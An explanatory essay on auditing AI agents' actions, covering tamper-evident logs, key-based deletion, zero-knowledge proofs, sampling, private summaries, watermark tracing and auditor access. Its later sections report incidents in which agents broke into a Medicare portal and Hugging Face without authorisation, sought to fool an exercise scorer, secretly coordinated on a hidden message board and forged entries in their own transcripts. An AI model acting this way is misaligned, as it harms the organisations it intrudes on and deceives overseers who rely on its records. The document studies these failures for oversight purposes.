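HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. Anyone who knows the key on one line can use it to compute the keys below it, but not those above. After a complaint, the company gives the auditor the key to the disputed email, which decrypts nothing else. She decrypts the email, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and uses an inclusion proof to confirm that the entry belongs to the published epoch.

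Bindschaedler and colleagues say this works only if the company cooperates and the auditor accepts keys to single events. If a court orders the company to hand over an epoch key, the recipient can derive the key to every event in that epoch. Epochs in their tests had 100 events each. The large company in the earlier cost estimate, which publishes once a minute, would have about 700,000 per epoch. Unless it used smaller groups for its keys than for its hashes, one order could expose all of those events. The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations makes this a plausible worry.

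Separate keys also let the company delete something from a log that nobody can edit. If it destroys every copy of an email's key, the encrypted email becomes unreadable, while the hashes in the log stay in place and the checks still work. This is harder when keys are derived from other keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying the event key isn't enough, since anyone with the epoch key can compute it again. By the same reasoning, destroying the epoch key isn't enough if the company keeps the master secret. To erase one email, the company would have to save the keys to all the other events separately and then destroy the epoch key and the master secret. A random key for each email would make deletion much simpler, but the company would have to store many more keys. Zhang proposes separate keys for each person or organisation but hasn't built this yet.

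The person who asked for the deletion also can't verify that no copy of the key survives in a backup.

Another option is to blank out part of a record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system does this and produces a signed statement that it found a secret at a certain place and removed it, so an auditor can see that something is missing and why. In a test with planted passwords and other credentials, the system removed all 14 types it was built to recognise and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. But the statement covers only what the scanner found, so a company can have a validly signed statement for a record that still contains a kind of secret the scanner doesn't recognise.

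### Guessing what a hash stands for

The commitment described earlier adds a long random number to the data before hashing, because otherwise someone could easily find predictable data by hashing guesses until one matched.

Suppose the company's agent sends a standard message in which only an eight-digit account number varies. A computer that tests a million numbers a second can try all 100 million possibilities in less than two minutes, so it will find the right one. Oswal's log would make guessing a little easier because it also records the size of the request, which lets the guesser skip messages of the wrong length.

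Oswal's published formula hashes only the request, without adding a random number. Some requests are still hard to guess because they contain something unpredictable, such as the fingerprint of an attachment the guesser has never seen, but an email without attachments lacks this protection.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe a random number either. Their entries are harder to guess because they hold much more, including the tool's output and the text shown to the person who approved the action. But an employee might know everything in an entry except one field, and could then test guesses about that field. An auditor with the whole log and three keys could likewise test guesses about the events she wasn't supposed to read. Guessing still works after the company has destroyed the key, because the hash covers the readable text and remains in the log. Zhang's plan avoids this by hashing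 the encrypted text. Once the key is gone, a guesser can't encrypt her guess to check it against the hash.

Using a random number also has a drawback. With a plain hash, the recipient of the email can check her copy against the log without asking anybody. With a random number, she also needs the number, and the company might refuse to give it to her or claim to have lost it. The company could solve this by sending her the number with the email. For a record meant to convince people outside the company, that seems better than leaving the hash open to guessing.

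### Whether a hash is still personal data

If the hash of an email counts as personal data, European law gives people rights over it, including the right to have it erased, which makes a permanent log hard to defend. The most relevant ruling is about pseudonymised data, in which names are removed or replaced with codes so that only someone with extra information can tell who the data are about.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The board passed pseudonymised data to a third party, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle data, found that the board had failed to inform the people concerned. A lower court annulled that finding, but the EU's highest court set the lower court's judgment aside in September 2025 (Court of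 Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The ruling partly favours each side. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the party that receives them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the board had that duty however little the recipient could see. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* argues that the ruling matters for private companies too, because that regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically.

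The court wasn't ruling on audit logs, but its reasoning suggests that whether a hash is personal data depends on who holds it. It probably still is for the company, which has the original email, or the key to it, and can easily connect the hash to the customer. It probably isn't for a stranger who sees 32 published bytes and has no way to link them to anyone. That conclusion looks much weaker if the stranger can find the account number in two minutes by guessing, so the random number may matter legally as well as technically.

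After the company destroys the email and its key, it can fairly argue that it can no longer identify anyone from the hash. But the rest of the entry still shows which tool the agent used and when. If the company's calendar shows that it dealt with only one customer at 14:07, it can still link the entry to her. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps records, and whether someone can link the remaining details to a person.

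### Proving a rule was kept without showing the email

So far the auditor has had to read the email to learn whether it broke a rule. A *zero-knowledge proof*, the method that Kroll and colleagues suggested for the visa lottery, might let the company prove to her that the email satisfies a rule without revealing anything else about it.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how this works. The company first rewrites the check as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The proof then shows that the company knows some secret *w* for which

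*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is the circuit, *x* is information that both sides can see and *y* is the result. For our email, *x* could be the hash in the log and the list of approved domains, *w* the email itself, and *y* the answer "yes". The circuit would check that the email matches the hash and that its recipient's domain is on the list.

Scaramuzza and colleagues wanted a bank to be able to prove that a credit score came from its approved model without revealing the model or the applicant's data. They measured how long a desktop computer took to prove a single output for models of various sizes.

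| Model | Parameters | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model of incomes | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the software |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Image-recognition networks | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds |

For the two smaller models, an auditor could check a proof in about a third of a second or less. Producing a proof is the greater burden because it slows the model down. The simplest model normally answers in about five millionths of a second, and the slower of the two programs made it roughly 130,000 times slower.

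The times for the image networks are almost identical because the software padded all their circuits to the same length. Scaramuzza and colleagues also ran each of these networks only once, so the times are little guide to how long a larger model would take.

The models behind today's agents are far larger than 3.5 million parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues list earlier zero-knowledge work on language models, but they didn't run one themselves. They quote a method called Priveri, which needs less computation but still took 22 seconds to produce one token with a model of seven billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token email would take over an hour. Priveri also gives weaker assurance, because it relies on random spot checks and on several parties not colluding.

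For the disputed email, the size of the model may not matter. The auditor needs to know whether the text in the log broke a rule, not which model wrote it, and checking a domain against a list takes far less computation than running a language model. Oswal would like to use a proof of this kind to close the gap in his design, since it would show that the reduced fields came from the request behind the hash. He hasn't built it, partly because operations on text are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, and partly because the agent would have to wait for the proof before acting. An auditor who investigates a complaint weeks later can wait. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise think full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave such proofs to future work, so none of these systems can yet prove anything about an agent's email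 without showing it.

The proofs also apply only to the model the bank committed to, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that the bank could be running a different one for its customers. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that behaved differently during emissions tests. To rule this out, a regulator needs separate evidence of what the bank's servers are running.

Above all, the company can prove only what it can state exactly. It could write a circuit to check that an email contains no eight-digit number from the customer database except the recipient's own. That check would catch another customer's account number written as digits, but not one the agent had spelled out in words, or a description that let the recipient recognise another customer. A proof therefore can't settle the complaint that the email disclosed too much, any more than a yes-or-no field could.

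The proof also starts from a hash that the company's own software computed. If the software hashed a harmless email and the agent sent a different one, the company could still prove that the harmless email followed every rule, and an auditor could detect the switch only by checking the recipient's copy.

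## Whether recording or reading less still finds what matters

Hashes, keys and proofs protect a record, but the company still has to keep all of it and pay people to read it. Recording fewer events, or reading only a sample or summary of them, saves money and exposes fewer people's information. The risk is that nobody records or reads an event that matters.

An AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The case is a good test of these remedies because OpenAI had records of the break-in but took weeks to discover it.

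### The records of the Medicare break-in

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research questions that it should have answered from published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament by the government to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant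 for tips from the public, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability five days later. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models had no authorisation for what they did and that the company should have handled its response better.

OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review only after its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI therefore had records of the June run, but for up to eight weeks nobody there recognised what they contained. It is less clear whether software screened the run in June and missed the break-in, or whether nothing checked the run. Australian government systems also failed to detect the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government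 health portal* (2026).

Finding the right run didn't immediately establish what had happened in it, either. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both the email and the statement say the review found no access to patients' records.

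The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, expected the work to take months, and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post that relays a report in the Guardian, puts the cost of the review at over $500,000 a day. At the storage price assumed earlier, 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 50 petabytes costs about $33,000 a day, so if these figures are right, OpenAI was paying about fifteen times as much to review the data as to store it.

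### Choosing what to leave out

A company could decide which tasks to record by how risky each one looks. OpenAI would then have had little reason to record this one, since a question about spending on skin medicines sounds harmless.

Choosing what to record by type of action works better. Nian and colleagues would record "policy-relevant actions", such as tool calls, outside requests, file operations and approvals, but not every internal state of the model. In the Medicare portal case, the agent ran commands and wrote files on somebody else's server, so a log of only its actions would have contained the evidence.

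Deciding how much detail to keep about each action is harder. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, OpenAI's model used a public mapping tool that supplies the credentials a visitor's browser needs, and the bureau's system returned its own configuration and logs. A log entry with only the tool, the time and the web address would look much like an ordinary visit. To tell whether the model went too far, an investigator would also need a record of what it asked for and what came back.

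How long records are kept matters as much as how detailed they are. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of the Medicare break-in weeks before it started looking. Keeping records for 90 days would have preserved that evidence, but not the evidence of another case. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI learned only on 29 September that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with non-public data on bushfires. The privacy objection to keeping these records was fairly weak because they came from OpenAI's own tests, but keeping six months of customers' emails would expose far more people.

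A company can also record less by logging a random share of its runs. If it logs one run in a hundred, it saves about 99% of the storage and exposes about 99% fewer people, but it has no record to check for 99 out of 100 customers who complain. If it records every run but reads only one in a hundred, it can still look up the other 99 after a complaint, but it has to store and protect them all. Recording only a sample is therefore useful for measuring how often an agent misbehaves, but close to useless for reconstructing a single incident.

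### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share *p* of the company's emails break a rule. A randomly chosen email is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a reviewer reads *n* emails and finds nothing wrong, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a clean sample less than 5% likely. The limit is where

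(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) After checking 3,000 emails and finding no violations, she can say that fewer than about one in 1,000 breaks the rule. If the company sends a million emails a day, almost 1,000 of them could still break it.

The table shows that sampling quickly becomes impractical as breaches get rarer. The last column again assumes five minutes per record and $40 an hour.

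| How common breaches are | Chance that 3,000 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3 million | $10 million |

OpenAI's break-ins were probably near or below the bottom row. Suppose that 1,000 runs out of two billion did something unauthorised. OpenAI would have had to read about six million random runs for a good chance of including even one of them. That would have revealed the problem but left nearly all of the unauthorised runs unfound, because reading 0.3% of runs at random finds, on average, 0.3% of the unauthorised ones. A company that has to notify every victim therefore can't rely on sampling to identify them.

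The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach she reads. If she misses half of them, 3,000 clean records bound the rate at 0.2%, not 0.1%. The bound applies only to the runs she sampled from, so if the company changes the model or its instructions, last month's clean sample is weak evidence about this month's emails.

### Reading where the risk is

Reviewers can find many more problems if they know where problems are likely. Suppose the company sends a million emails a day, 100 of which disclose too much, and its reviewers have time to read 3,000. Software marks 10,000 emails as suspicious because, say, they contain an account number or go to an address the company has never written to. The reviewers read 2,000 of the suspicious emails and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000.

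| Bad emails among the suspicious ones | Found by a random sample of 3,000 | Found by the weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.3 a day | 18 a day |
| 1 of 100 (the marking is no better than chance) | 0.3 a day | 0.3 a day |
| None | 0.3 a day | 0.1 a day |

The gain can be sixtyfold, and the loss is limited if reviewers still read some ordinary emails. But they find 18 bad emails a day only if somebody already knows what a bad email looks like. In the Medicare case, weighting by the agent's task would have steered reviewers away from the break-in. They would have been led to it by weighting for the action, which was writing files to a government server. Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to spend on monitoring according to risk has the same weakness, because a company that ranks its agents by their jobs may watch the wrong ones.

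A weighted sample also gives a shaky estimate of how many bad emails there are. To correct for the uneven reading, the company has to count each bad email it finds as

1 / (the probability that the reviewers would read it)

which is 5 for a suspicious email and 990 for an ordinary one. If the reviewers find 18 suspicious bad emails, the estimate is 90 a day. If they also happen to find one among the ordinary emails, it jumps to 1,080. A thousand clean ordinary emails leave room for nearly 3,000 bad ones a day in that group, so a company that advertises how few breaches its reviewers found hasn't said much about the emails they hardly looked at.

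Weighting also changes whose emails get read. A purely random sample exposes all customers equally. In the weighted sample, a customer whose emails look suspicious is about 200 times as likely as anyone else to have a stranger read them. If the software marks emails that mention money trouble or illness, the people who most want privacy are the most likely to have their emails read.

### Reading summaries

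A company can also let software read everything and show people only a summary. The best-known tool of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. The name stands for "Claude insights and observations", and Anthropic built it to learn how people use its Claude models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, describes the steps that protect privacy roughly as follows:

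1. A language model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It removes clusters that contain few chats or users, for example those with fewer than 50 chats.
4. A model grades the summary of each remaining cluster for privacy on a scale from 1, for summaries with names or locations, to 5, for those with only general details.

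The email company could run something similar on its own log. It might learn that its agent sent thousands of delivery updates and also 60 messages giving customers' account numbers to a supplier. Nobody needs to have anticipated that problem, which is an advantage over written rules and weighted samples. But if the agent made the mistake only once, the email would either disappear in the third step or be lost in a large cluster of ordinary replies to customers. The threshold protects the customer by hiding rare events, so it can also hide the one the complaint is about.

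The protection isn't certain either. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages, especially if the stages fail on the same chats. This could happen when the writer and the grader are both language models, since a detail that one doesn't recognise as personal may get past the other. The threshold of 50 is also only reliable if the chats come from people who don't know about one another. An attacker could open enough accounts to write 49 chats like the one she expects from her target, and bring a cluster up to the threshold with the target as the only real user in it.

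Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) replaces these judgements with a mathematical guarantee. A language model again describes each conversation and picks out keywords. The software clusters the conversations with a method that limits the influence of any one of them, counts the keywords in each cluster, and adds random noise to the counts. It then publishes a summary based on the keywords that are still common after the noise is added. Liu and colleagues found that Urania did better on a simple privacy test than a Clio-style system without the guarantee, and still extracted meaningful insights.

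*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of what people ask image generators to make, builds on the method and describes that comparison in more detail. An attack designed to detect whether a given conversation was in the data revealed very little, and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones. The preference is surprising because Urania's summaries are made with less information. Perhaps general keywords make a summary clearer than many specific details do, but Google was evaluating its own tool, and a summary that evaluators prefer may not help an auditor.

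*SHIP* (2026) treats Urania as a private version of Clio and proposes a newer system to improve on it. According to the paper, existing methods mostly count one attribute at a time. From such counts, the email company could learn roughly how many emails contained an account number and how many went to outsiders, but not how many did both, which is usually what an auditor needs to know.

### What differential privacy hides

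Urania's guarantee is called *differential privacy*. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. In symbols, let *M* be the procedure that produces the result, and let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of data that differ in one person's data. Then for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

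ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for that limit failing. If the company counts the customers who received a refund and adds noise calibrated to ε = 1, the published figure will typically be off by one or two. An error that small hardly matters when the true count is 12,000, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular customer was counted.

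Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the agent leaked one customer's account number in an email. Let *D* be the log with that email in it, *D*′ the log without it, and *S* the set of published results that would make the auditor raise the alarm. If she accepts a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases, then at ε = 1 she will catch a real leak at most e × 5%, or about 14%, of the time (ignoring δ). The inequality holds for every *S*, so no other rule for raising the alarm can exceed this limit. A looser setting such as ε = 3 would allow her a reliable alarm, but it would also give a snoop equally good odds of learning about the same customer.

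Better engineering couldn't fix this, because differential privacy is designed to stop anyone from detecting one person's presence from the result, and the auditor is trying to detect exactly that. The same conflict arises when a safety team is looking for the one user planning an attack, or for one break-in among billions of runs.

The conflict fades when a fault affects many people. If a new version of the agent leaks a thousand account numbers, noise that changes the count by one or two won't hide the leak. Differentially private summaries therefore suit audits of general behaviour. A service that keeps no conversations could also use them to learn something about its own faults, if it computed the summary before deleting the text. But to find out what happened in one customer's case, somebody still has to open the original record, so the company must have kept it.

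The guarantee also doesn't protect people mentioned in other people's data, because differential privacy only limits the influence of each person who contributes data. If three hundred pupils complain to a chatbot about the same teacher, his name could pass as a common keyword. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* asserts that the summaries won't contain personal details even if the keywords do, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this for people like the teacher. *Clio* raises a related worry that aggregate figures can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anybody in it.

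### Tracing the text when the log is gone

If nobody kept a usable log, the email may still be in the recipient's inbox. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, called implicit execution tracing, for working out from the text alone which agent wrote which part. *Auditable Agents* relies on this method for its experiments on missing logs.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but it adds up over many tokens. An auditor with all the keys slides a window along the text and scores how well each key fits the tokens inside it. When the best-fitting key changes, she infers that another agent took over. In tests of a small language model on arithmetic and school mathematics, the marking did not significantly change the model's accuracy.

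With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Commercial language models guessing from the wording got at most about 32% right. But a statistical method that only compared the wording with a profile of each agent, with no hidden marks, got 73% to 77% right, so the marks added roughly ten percentage points.

Nian and colleagues also report a much lower figure, 21.5% to 24.5%, for transcripts without the agents' names. This is the share of failed tasks in which an analysis named the agent responsible for the failure, so it isn't directly comparable with the higher figure. Naming the responsible agent is a harder problem, which the same analysis solved only 33% to 54% of the time even with the names in place. Without names or marks, it scored between 0% and 4.2%.

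Nian and colleagues call the result non-trivial, which seems generous. A random guess would be right 25% of the time among four agents and about 17% among six, so 21.5% to 24.5% may be no better than guessing. This comparison is rough because the tests with four to six agents used a different set of transcripts. The scores near zero exaggerate the benefit of the marks. They are worse than guessing because the analysis has no names to choose from when the transcript contains none. Finding the step where things went wrong was even harder, and the analysis succeeded at most 15% of the time even with the marks.

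For the disputed email, the method might show which of the company's agents wrote the paragraph with the account number. The number itself would provide little evidence, because an agent copying eight digits from a database has no choice of words for the key to influence.

It also works only if everyone cooperates beforehand. Every agent has to mark its text honestly, and a company that rents its model would need the provider to do the marking. Nian, Cao and colleagues say that heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal and that they haven't addressed deliberate removal or forgery. An employee who asked another AI model to rephrase the email before sending it could accidentally make the text untraceable.

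## Whether outside auditors can look without taking secrets away

A company can keep a complete, readable record and still refuse to show it to an outside auditor, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy or its trade secrets. If the company built its own model, a thorough auditor may also want the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

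The auditor also has secrets to protect. Suppose she has written 500 requests designed to trick the agent into disclosing an account number. If the company reads them before the test, it can train the agent to refuse those 500 and change nothing else. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 position paper in which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call for *mutual privacy* and argue that outsiders can't evaluate proprietary systems effectively without it.

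AI systems can also use what they know about a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they had solved each exercise. The agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

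### What developers fear

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator could harm a developer that gives her access to its model. She could work out details of the model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If she had a version of the model that never refuses requests, she could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

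Developers therefore tend to give evaluators limited access and little time. Many evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, and they get only days to do it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

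| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update to an existing model |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal signals and substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | All the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | A release that depends on the evaluation's result |

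Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries would probably contain the risks. A developer could give evaluators accounts that expire, have them read documents in a supervised room, and log every file they open. These measures take staff time, which the researchers treat as a separate obstacle.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and employs Wijk and Cotra, had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. But a developer that gives an outside organisation access to its unreleased models has to rely on that organisation's security as well as its own.

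### A machine that neither side can open

Charnock and colleagues mention a technical remedy that could protect both parties. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a processor that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read the program's data. A joint evaluation might work like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will put her questions to the model, and both inspect its code.
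2. The processor loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The company then sends in its weights and the auditor sends in her questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to reveal, such as the share of the 500 requests that produced a leak.

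The attestation shows both sides which program is running on a genuine chip. Like a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't show whether the company's customers get the same model. Researchers have also defeated protections of this kind by physically tampering with servers, and the company under audit may well keep the server in its own building.

Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

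Even a perfect enclave would suit only an auditor who knows in advance what she wants to measure, such as the leak rate for 500 requests. Someone investigating the disputed email reads one entry, becomes suspicious and asks for another, so neither side can write a program for the investigation beforehand.

### How much access an audit needs

If some audits need less access than others, a developer could protect more of its secrets without weakening the audit. Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating auditors with *probes*, small neural networks each trained to answer one audit question about another model. They varied three resources: how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which stood for computing power.

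Let *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*) be the quality of the best audit they found with access ℓ, *n* queries and a probe of size *p*. If

*P*(ℓ₁, *n*₁, *p*) = *P*(ℓ₂, *n*₂, *p*), where ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ and *n*₁ > *n*₂

then extra queries can make up for less access, and the two combinations give an exchange rate between them. A company that won't reveal the inside of its model might offer the auditor more queries instead.

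The table shows results for three audit questions. For the fairness gap, it gives the error of the estimate, so a larger fall is better. For the other two, it gives the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Models audited | More access | More queries | A larger probe |
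|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the model's fairness gap? | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Did the developer swap the answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Is the model lying? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

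The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average output for two groups of people:

gap = | average output for group 1 − average output for group 2 |

The auditor needs only the model's outputs, so her main difficulty is getting enough of them. Suppose half the people in each group get a positive answer. If she tests the model on 50 people from each group, the measured difference between the groups' positive rates has a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points. To halve that, she needs 200 people from each group. A cap on her queries could therefore make this audit too imprecise, even if the developer showed her every layer of the model.

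In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute to be as close as possible to the real query while getting the opposite answer with similar confidence. A probe that saw only the answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better when it could see the model's raw score and internal layers. The layer nearest the input helped noticeably, probably because it retained some information about the query that later layers had lost. An average of 0.69 is weak grounds for accusing a developer of fraud, although it includes auditors with very few queries and very small probes. The developer might also fake the internal signals, which Goyal and colleagues consider harder than changing an answer.

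The experimenters tested lie detection on replies from four openly available models, which they had sometimes instructed to deceive. Access and data could partly replace each other. A probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Access to more of the model added little, which helps developers that would rather not reveal all of it.

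However, the benefit of deeper access differed between models. Using the text of the reply alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers continued to improve the score. A law that set one level of access for everyone might give an auditor more than she needs for one model and too little for another.

The probes also learned to detect one kind of lie rather than lying in general. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on lies like those in their training and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of those other kinds, a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, and there the scores for Llama and Mistral's model fell to about chance. More training data often made this problem worse.

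These are small experiments, and the first two used classifiers with only five input features and invented data. The general pattern should still hold for larger models where there is a clear reason for it. For example, a swapped answer that looks normal from the outside will look just as normal if the model is a thousand times larger. The specific numbers are much less likely to hold. Goyal and colleagues' contour plots show the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are, though a cleverer method might outperform them all. Drawing the curves also requires full access and the true answers, and the auditor of a secret model has neither. The curves can therefore help a regulator decide what to ask for, but an auditor can't use them to check whether her own audit has worked.

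### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct an incident, which none of these simulations involves. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI invited the three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercise itself had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company was investigating itself.

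About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the outside researchers couldn't query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. The outside researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. But OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had secretly built. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions in some depth.

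OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is more worrying because the agents were trying to defeat the check itself.

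The researchers would have published a thinner account if OpenAI had held them to two days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way would tend to miss agents that had helped plan the attack without taking part in it. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their findings.

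They also checked whether the company had given them enough by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity, because many had gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points. Still, an auditor who has two records of the same events can check each against the other, which is far better than taking the company's word. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI hadn't preserved about 10% of the logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the software environments in which the agents worked.

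The agents had learned to make the transcripts show one command when they had run another, and at least 96 transcripts contained such false entries. In one, an agent appeared to ask the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because it would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. METR later argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

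The researchers had access to the transcripts, but there was too much text for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each one and almost a century of full-time work for all 1,300. The researchers instead used AI agents to read them, with about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also made up about 5% of the attackers. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

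In this inquiry, computing power determined how much of the evidence anyone could examine, although it mattered little for detecting lies in Goyal and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI also limited how fast the researchers could use its model, which gave it another form of control. They could work efficiently on their later visits partly because OpenAI agreed to raise that limit.

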